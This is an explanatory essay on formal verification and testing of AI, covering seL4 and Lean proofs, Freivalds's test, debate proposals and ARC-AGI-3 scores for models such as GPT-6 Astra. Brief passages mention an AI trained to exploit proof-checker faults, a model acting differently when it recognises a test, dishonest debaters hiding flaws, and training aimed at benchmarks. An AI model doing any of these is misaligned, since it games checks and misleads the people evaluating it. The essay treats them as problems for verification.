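In 2009 the team had to assume that the compiler, which translates C into the processor's own instructions, made no mistakes. They later removed this assumption by proving that the translated code matches the C, as Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. They also proved that the kernel prevents programs from reading or changing data without permission. Other assumptions remain:

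- The roughly 600 lines of assembly code, written directly in the processor's instructions, are correct.
- The 1,200 lines that start the kernel are correct.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches (small, fast memories) correctly.
- The hardware works as its makers describe, and nobody tampers with it.

The seL4 Foundation adds that the proof doesn't rule out timing leaks, where one program obtains a secret by measuring how long another takes. Heiser notes that the proof applies only when the kernel runs on a single core.

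A 2026 release of seL4 fixed problems in versions of the kernel without proofs and in code that the proofs don't cover. Some of the changes affected security, and Anthropic had reported several of the problems. The audit concentrated on the unproved parts, so it didn't test the proofs, but it shows that a partly proved system can still have faults in the parts without proofs.

### Why only the checker needs to be trusted

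Few people will ever read 200,000 lines of proof, and they don't need to. Isabelle's methods of searching for proofs are complicated and could contain mistakes, but only a small core of the program can accept a statement as a theorem, and only if each step follows from earlier ones by a basic rule of logic. One such rule is that "B" follows from "A" and "if A, then B". A mistake elsewhere in Isabelle can waste people's time but can't turn a false statement into a theorem. A separate small program can also recheck the finished proof.

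The checker contains no information about operating systems. Given enough time, it could check a proof about a system of any complexity, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a checker must be more complex than what it checks. The later proof that the compiled code matches the C relies on several larger automatic tools, so it requires more trust.

Small checkers can have mistakes too. Lean, a similar program that many mathematicians use, also has a small core, and Lean (2026) lists several independent versions of it, so users can check a proof with more than one. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two faults in the core, either of which could have let a malicious program pass off a false statement as a theorem. Patrick Hulin found one with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, according to release notes from Lean (2026). Ramana Kumar found the other, which could be exploited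 even under the procedure that Lean recommends for untrusted proofs, according to later notes from Lean (2026). Kumar also showed that a false proof could get past an independent checker, but only by exploiting an unrelated fault in an older version of that checker. A forum summary, *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, concludes that checking with a second core still works if users keep both up to date.

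In September, the security company Trail of Bits got Lean to accept a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by exploiting a fault outside Lean's core (*A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* describes a project to prove that a checker for Lean is correct. The project has already exposed one fault.

An honest mistake in a proof is unlikely to trigger one of these faults. Developers who train an AI system to get its proofs accepted should be more careful, because the training would reward the system for finding the faults.

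### Checking an answer without finding it

A proof checker is one example of a weak checker that can reliably check a much stronger solver. Freivalds's test, from the 1970s, is another, and it doesn't even need a proof. It checks the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a powerful computer claims that A × B = C:

```
A = | 1 2 |    B = | 5 6 |    C = | 19 22 |
    | 3 4 |        | 7 8 |        | 43 51 |
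```

To get each entry of the product, you multiply a row of A by a column of B, number by number, and add the results. The bottom-right entry should be 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50, so the computer has made a mistake. The checker can discover this without working out the product:

1. Toss two coins to choose a pair *r* of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply B by *r*, which means adding up the columns of B that *r* marks with a 1.
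3. Multiply A by the result.
4. Multiply C by *r* and compare. If C is correct, the two answers must be equal.

There are four equally likely pairs:

| *r* | B × *r* | A × (B × *r*) | C × *r* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | mistake survives |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | mistake survives |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | mistake found |
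| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | mistake found |

A wrong product of any size passes the check at most half the time. If a column of C contains a mistake, the possible choices of *r* can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in whether they include that column. Including it changes the gap between the two answers, so the gap can't be zero for both choices, and at least one of them reveals the mistake. A wrong product therefore has at most a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, about one in a million, of passing 20 independent checks.

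Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns takes a billion multiplications by the usual method, while 20 checks take about 60 million. But the coin tosses have to stay secret until the solver has answered. If the solver's owner knew that the checker would choose (1, 0), they could put any numbers in the second column and still pass the check.

Interactive proofs extend this idea by letting the checker ask questions. Suppose a woman tells her colour-blind friend that his two balls, which look identical to him, are different colours. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks her whether he did. If she can see a difference, she can always answer correctly. If she can't, she has to guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. He can therefore check her claim by repeating the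 test, even though he can't see the difference himself.

In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that a checker with modest computing power can verify the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take the checker longer than the age of the universe. The problem must have an exact mathematical form, the solver must not know the checker's random choices in advance, and the checker must accept a tiny chance of error. The solver may also need enormous computing power to answer the checker's questions.

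AI researchers have tried to adapt this to questions without an exact form. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed training two AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than telling one. But a dishonest debater can hide a flaw in an argument so large that the honest one can't find it. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras described rules of debate under which the honest side needs only about as much computing power as its opponent. The result depends on assumptions about how stable the answers are, and a human judge can still make mistakes that a mathematical checker can't.

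### Rice's theorem and programs designed for proof

Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, rules out a general procedure for deciding which programs behave in a certain way, so it seems to leave little room for verification.

If a procedure could tell whether any given program will ever print a password, it could also settle Goldbach's conjecture. We could give it a program that searches for a counterexample to the conjecture and prints a password if the search stops. Any other program could replace the search, so the procedure could also decide whether any given program stops. A diagonal argument shows that no procedure can do that for every program.

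The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, and checkers that sometimes return "don't know". Klein and colleagues proved that every request to seL4 eventually finishes, although no procedure can answer that kind of question for all programs. They made the proof easier by avoiding some features of C and by letting outside events interrupt the kernel only at a few chosen points. A customer can also refuse to run any program that comes without a proof, so the supplier has to write a program it can provide a proof for.

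The theorem is often irrelevant to a trained network. A network with fixed weights and a limit on the length of its input always finishes, so in principle someone could check its answer to every possible input. In practice there are far too many inputs, since a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰⁰ texts of 100 words.

A proof can cover many inputs at once. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved facts about small experimental networks, each with 300 artificial neurons, that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. One requirement was that a network must not report that all is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Today's language models are vastly larger, and it is much harder to say exactly what they should do.

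### Nobody has a specification for good judgement

The team could write a specification for seL4 because they had decided what the kernel was for. But Klein and colleagues wrote that a cynic might say the proof shows only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They accepted that it can't show that the specification describes what users expect. Heiser adds that no proof can, because people's expectations are informal. The team could only come closer to showing this by proving more facts about the specification, such as that it protects confidential data.

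A specification can also leave something out. A forum thread from bumbledraven (2026), *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*, discusses a program with a Lean proof in which a tester found two faults. One let an attacker stop the program from working, which the specification did not forbid. The other was in Lean's supporting software, which the proof assumed was correct.

Nobody has written a specification for human-level intelligence or for good judgement. To prove that an AI system never gives advice a sensible person would regret following, someone would first have to define "sensible" and "regret" in terms of the system's inputs and outputs, for every subject people might ask about. The specialists who rated MYCIN couldn't agree on how to treat even ten patients.

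This would give premise 3 some support if proof were the only way to verify human-level intelligence. But the difficulty doesn't seem to come from a limit on self-knowledge. Nobody has a formal specification of a good restaurant or a fair contract either, and people who understood their own brains perfectly would still have to agree on what counts as good judgement.

### Proposals for AI with formal guarantees

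Some researchers want to prove that an AI system is safe without specifying its intelligence. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed an approach they called guaranteed safe AI. It needs a mathematical model of how the system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier must produce a proof, or at least a limit on the probability of harm, that holds as long as the world model is accurate.

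In the hospital example, a few lines of code could enforce a maximum dose. Under this proposal, engineers would also model how quickly patients clear the drug and specify a safe range for its concentration in the blood. The system could recommend a dose only if the verifier had a proof that the concentration would stay in that range. This guarantee would be more useful to doctors than a fixed maximum, but it could fail for a patient whose kidneys work less well than the engineers assumed.

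Andrew Dickson made this criticism in general terms on LessWrong in 2024. He argued that proofs apply to models, not to the physical world, and that the threats people worry about most involve things like human bodies and societies, which nobody can model or measure in enough detail. Supporters can reply that engineers build safe bridges with approximate models, and that a guarantee with stated assumptions is better than none. This reply is convincing for a drug pump or a power grid, but less convincing for a general assistant, because the model would have to predict what people will do with the assistant's advice.

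Writing proofs is becoming less of an obstacle. In 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for such proofs, but on only 27% in Lean. Heiser reports that early trials suggest automatic tools can verify the small components of LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4. In both cases, people still have to decide what the specification should require.

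### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics should be the easiest field in which to check work against a specification, because a theorem already states what its proof has to show. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased AI model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant.

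Many of the results come with Lean proofs, which a computer can check. OpenAI said that results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI had been stricter in August, when it released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Its staff had helped to formalize those proofs in Lean, and it took responsibility for their correctness.

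The first errors became known within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found the error in an internal audit, while Infobae's November article credits outside experts.

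Independent checking has been slow since then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

Mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement in a Lean proof means what the manuscript claims, because a small slip can make a theorem trivial. If someone stating Goldbach's conjecture accidentally limited it to even primes above 2, Lean would accept a one-line proof, because no such numbers exist. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* makes the same general point about assumptions, and adds that people still have to judge whether a result matters.

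But checking a statement and its definitions usually takes far less work than checking the proof. This matters because some of the manuscripts are almost unreadable. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior colleague of its author found one about a favourite problem unintelligible. If such a manuscript has a Lean proof of the right statement, mathematicians can be confident that the result is true without following the argument. Otherwise, somebody has to understand the argument well enough to check it by hand.

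## GPT-6 Astra and the test of human-level intelligence

Nobody has a specification of human-level intelligence, so checkers can't prove that a machine meets one and have to rely mostly on tests that compare it with people. Turing proposed one such test, the imitation game, in a 1950 paper, but he also warned there about how little a machine's behaviour reveals.

### Turing's wager

Turing was replying to the objection that people can't be machines because no set of laws governs their behaviour. He answered that such laws might exist even if nobody could discover them by watching people. He had set up a small program on a computer in Manchester, using only 1,000 units of storage, that took a sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to a number they hadn't tried. Later writers gave the name "Turing's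 wager" to the similar claim that nobody could infer a detailed mathematical model of the brain within a reasonable time, which Turing had suggested was a thousand years.

An observer could avoid the problem by trying every number, but there are 10¹⁶ of them, including those that start with zeros. At two seconds each, that would take about 630 million years. A modern computer that ran the program a billion times a second would finish in under four months, but if the numbers had thirty-two digits instead of sixteen, it would need about 3 million billion years.

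Turing's example shows that outsiders may learn almost nothing from a program's past replies about how it works or what it will do with a new input. Another program could give the same replies as Turing's for a billion numbers and a different reply for the next one. Outsiders can learn more if they already know something about how such systems work, as Tim Coe did with the Pentium.

An examiner has an easier job than Turing's observer because she doesn't have to predict the machine's exact replies. She could learn a good deal about whether Turing's program usually replies within two seconds by timing its replies to a few hundred numbers. Someone testing for human-level intelligence likewise needs to mark the machine's answers, which people can often do without being able to predict them.

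### What a clean run of tests establishes

Suppose the examiner draws 300 tasks at random from a large collection, and the machine gets all of them right. She can work out how often it might still fail on the rest:

1. If the machine fails a fraction *p* of the tasks in the collection, its chance of passing *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
2. She looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening, so she solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
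3. For large *n* the answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

With 300 tests, 3/*n* is 1%. A machine that failed 1% of the tasks would pass all 300 only about 4.9% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.049. The examiner can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The probability that this particular machine is that good need not be 95%, because it also depends on what she knew about the machine beforehand.

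Ruling out rare failures takes many tests. To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million tests without a failure. The Pentium got about one in 9 billion random divisions wrong, so Intel would have needed to test about 27 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of finding the fault.

The bound also applies only to tasks like those she sampled. Results on 300 algebra problems are little evidence of whether the machine can comfort a friend, and 300 rewordings of one problem are closer to one test than to 300. An attacker searches for the 1% of inputs that fail rather than choosing inputs at random. The calculation is also invalid if the machine behaves differently when it recognises a test. Inspecting the weights can sometimes detect this, but can't yet rule it out.

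Testing for human-level intelligence in this way would require a collection that fairly represents the whole range of human mental tasks, and nobody has such a collection.

### Is "human-level" a contradiction?

One critic of the term argues that no such collection could exist, because "human-level intelligence" has the same defect as the "set of all sets" in mathematics. Mathematicians once assumed that any property defines a set, such as the set of all red things or the set of all even numbers. In 1901 Bertrand Russell asked about the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. If it contains itself, then by definition it doesn't, and if it doesn't, then it does.

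Mathematicians avoided the paradox by adopting a stricter rule, the axiom of specification. Instead of {*x* | *P*(*x*)}, the set of everything with property *P*, they allowed only {*x* ∈ *A* | *P*(*x*)}, the set of members of an existing set *A* that have property *P*. Under this rule there can be no set of all sets. If there were one, anyone could use the rule to select Russell's set from it, and the contradiction would return.

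The critic thinks human intelligence is like the set of all sets because it refers to itself. People think about how they think and learn how to learn, and each such reflection is a further ability, so no list of human abilities is ever complete. On this view, the question of when machines will reach human level has no defined answer. The critic proposes instead to start with sets of tasks people can name, such as a software engineer's work, and test what share of them a machine can do.

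The analogy with Russell's set fails because an open-ended list isn't a contradiction. The whole numbers never run out, yet they are well defined. Russell's set is contradictory because its definition requires it both to contain and not to contain itself. People's ability to reflect on their abilities creates no such contradiction. Learning how to learn is one more entry on the list, and so is thinking about learning how to learn. "Human-level intelligence" is vague, but a vague term such as "tall" can still describe real people.

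People can also compare two things without listing everything either can do. A teacher can tell that one pupil speaks better French than another without writing down every sentence each could say. Showing that a machine falls short of human level is easier still, since it takes only one ordinary mental task that people do well and the machine does badly, but it's much harder to show that no such task exists.

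The critic's proposal is still a good one because the 3/*n* bound applies only to a particular collection of tasks, which someone has to name first. But the named sets are less clearly defined than the critic suggests. "Software engineering" has no official list of tasks, and the job changes as tools improve. A claim that a machine can do 80% of it also depends on whether fixing a typo and redesigning a database each count as one task.

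### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small video games meant to compare people and machines on unfamiliar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how its designers built and tested the games. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term many people use to mean human-level AI.

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The player has to explore, work out what the objects do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games have no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge doesn't help much. They are also turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

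The designers paid members of the public to play at a testing centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people solved each game, not that any one person could solve them all.

The foundation scores a machine as follows:

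1. For each level, divide the human baseline by the number of actions the machine took. The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished that level.
2. Square the result. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A level it doesn't finish counts as zero.
3. Average the levels in each game, giving later ones more weight, and then average the games. Caps stop a machine from making up for unfinished levels by being very quick on others.

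The baseline leaves out everyone who never finished the level, so a typical tester would probably score well below 100%. A perfect score means performing as well as a fairly successful player, which is one answer to which humans a human-level machine has to match.

The main scores come from the "semi-private" set of 55 games, which the foundation doesn't publish but does run on companies' systems:

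| Date in 2026 | Best model | How it played | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | official test | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | official test | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The spring results showed little sign of the jump. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The July figure comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), which notes that there was time to test the model at only one level of reasoning effort. Its score might have been higher or lower at another level.

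### Two scores for one model

A harness is the software that passes each frame of the game to the model and sends the model's move back. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that they fit in the model's memory.

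In July, OpenAI had complained about the official set-up in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its GPT-5.6 Sol model had solved open problems in mathematics but did badly at these games. When OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning and compressed the conversation, it finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Those scores came from different harnesses, so they don't show how much better Astra is than Sol.

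The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. The human testers had no notepads, but they could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, and the Standard harness partly prevents a model from doing so. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing different companies' models because it treats them all alike. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and now reports both scores.

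These results also show that a low score may be weak evidence that a machine lacks a capacity, because a failed test shows only that the machine couldn't do the task under those conditions. The same Astra model got both scores on the same day. If ARC Prize had run only the Standard test, people could reasonably have concluded that Astra was well short of the human baseline.

### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

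In the adapter, at maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI systems could finish the games. It now says Astra has surpassed people on this measure.

That measure counts only moves in the game, not the computing the model does between them. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempted game, before bonuses. Whether Astra learned the games "as efficiently as a human" therefore depends on the resource measured, and it was far less efficient by cost.

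ARC Prize withholds the label because of the benchmark's limits, not because of cost. When it launched the benchmark, it said that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. The games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, whereas real problems are often open-ended. A person trying to settle a family argument or find a new career, for example, can't be sure that a solution exists.

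The psychologist Gary Marcus raised a similar doubt in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which disputed the claim by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that Astra is AGI. Marcus was impressed by the compact notes Astra made during play, which recorded where objects were, how they worked and which moves to make next. He has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of this kind. But he thought the key question was how robust the ability is, and he expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks. He also complained that outsiders knew little about how the system works, which made him less confident about what it can and can't do.

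Other models soon caught up on the benchmark. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October. For November, it lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. These scores are comparable with Astra's 62.7% only if the models used the same harness.

Even if the 55 games were independent random samples from a much larger collection, a perfect score would only put an upper bound of 3/*n*, or about 5%, on the failure rate, so the model could still fail one such game in twenty. That bound would apply to more games by the same designers, but not to other kinds of problem. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users were pointing out the model's failures the day after its perfect score.

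### Definitions that disagree

Disagreements about whether Astra is AGI are partly about what the term means. ARC Prize applies it to a system that could learn every skill people can, as efficiently as they do. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* contrasts the charter with a scale that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023, which runs from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". An emerging AGI only has to equal or slightly exceed an unskilled human at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

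The DeepMind researchers placed ChatGPT and Gemini in the emerging category in 2023, so Astra belongs at least there. Its exact level is harder to settle because the proposal doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many to use, or how to measure the skill of the humans used for comparison.

Video game scores are mostly irrelevant to OpenAI's definition. An EconoTimes article from October 2026 notes that the scores don't settle whether Astra meets the economic standard, and that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, which is a good result but doesn't establish that the model outperforms people at most paid work. Cooking, nursing and building are economically valuable too, and a definition that counts them is much harder to meet.

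So the same model can be AGI by one definition and not by another, even when everyone agrees on what it can do. Panigrahy and Sharan's definition of human-level reasoning is even stricter, because it requires a system to solve every problem that any human can provably solve.

| Definition of AGI | Does GPT-6 Astra meet it? |
|---|---|
| DeepMind's "emerging" level: matches an unskilled human at many non-physical tasks | Yes |
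| OpenAI's charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Not shown |
| ARC Prize: can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human | Not shown |
| Yampolskiy: can learn anything that any agent can learn | Almost certainly not, and neither do humans |

### Humans are not general intelligences

The last row comes from Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, who thinks people shouldn't use "AGI" and "human-level AI" for the same thing. He imagines a company that announces a human-level AI and invites you to try it. You ask it to multiply 317 by 913 and it can't. The company explains that most people can't do this either, so the system is working as advertised. (The answer is 289,421.)

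Yampolskiy's main argument is that some things can be learned, but not by people. He takes one example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Roughly one million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon shuffled an infant's fibres at random, the signal would contain the same information, but the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Software could cope with a fixed shuffle much more easily. Yampolskiy concludes that people are general only within the tasks that suit human brains.

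This seems right, and it means a machine can match a person without being able to learn everything. But Yampolskiy also infers from his definitions that AGI is the same as superintelligence, and that the step from human level to superintelligence will therefore be sudden. We can't work out from a definition how long engineers will take to get from one kind of machine to another.

His distinction also shows that an exam comparing machines with people can't measure abilities that no human has, because it contains only tasks that people can do. A machine that scores 100% might be about as capable as a successful human player, or far more capable.

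The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural, because different abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are bad at long-term planning. If she is right, a machine that matched the best people at everything would do something no single person can. A fair test of human-level intelligence would need a lower standard, and people could reasonably disagree about which one.

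### High scores that measure the wrong thing

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine that does well on an exam may lack abilities that a person with the same result would have. A bar exam is useful because people who pass it usually have other abilities a lawyer needs, such as understanding what a client is worried about, but nobody can assume the same of a machine.

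ARC Prize deliberately produced an extreme example, the "Human Intelligence Harness" listed on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. The foundation built as much human knowledge of the public games into the harness as it could. The harness scored 95.3% in April, when the official scores of leading models were still below 1%, but that score measures the intelligence of the people who wrote it.

Some versions of the problem are harder to catch. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. Training can have a similar effect. While solving puzzles from an earlier version of the benchmark, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the puzzles' colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this strongly suggests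 that the model had seen a lot of similar data.

The foundation therefore made its private games differ from the public ones, but companies can still generate many lookalike games and train on them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* says Anthropic hadn't explained the July jump, and calls targeted training a plausible cause. That doesn't prove targeted training caused the jump, and a model trained this way might also get better at other unfamiliar problems.

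The best way to find out is to try different tasks. Inkling 2 Small, for example, scored 96.5% on the first version of the benchmark and 81.7% on the second, but only 2.55% on the third. Its makers could have cited either of the first two results as evidence of general reasoning, but the third would have contradicted that claim.

Work tasks provide a similar check on the newest models. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. This measure is demanding, since a model with a 91% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt would score about the same. But the result suggests that the model is less reliable with spreadsheets than its perfect score on the games might lead people to expect.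 Without human results on the same questions, it doesn't show that the model is below human level.

### When the tests run out

A test can also measure the right thing but become too easy. Five of the models on ARC Prize's list score 98.5% on the first version of the benchmark, so it can no longer distinguish between them. Scores on the third version rose from below 1% to nearly 100% in about six months. These high scores are no reason to doubt the models' ability, which may exceed what the test can measure.

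Examiners can't tell from the score alone whether a test is too easy or measures the wrong thing, and the two problems need different remedies. If the test is too easy, its designers can write harder tasks of the same kind. If it measures the wrong thing, harder tasks of the same kind may only reward more of the wrong training, so examiners need new kinds of task that nobody could have prepared for.

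Running out of tests can also be informative when the tasks are easy for people. ARC Prize describes its aim as measuring the remaining gap between AI and human-level intelligence, and each version of its benchmark is a search for tasks that people can do and AI can't. Suppose many independent groups searched for years, across every kind of mental task, and found none that ordinary people did clearly better than a certain machine. It would be reasonable to call that machine human-level, even without a complete description of human intelligence. The conclusion could still be wrong, because the next group might find such a task.

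That search is far from finished. After Astra's result, ARC Prize said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. Both would be useful to measure, but most people can't do either, so a machine could fail such a test and still have human-level intelligence.
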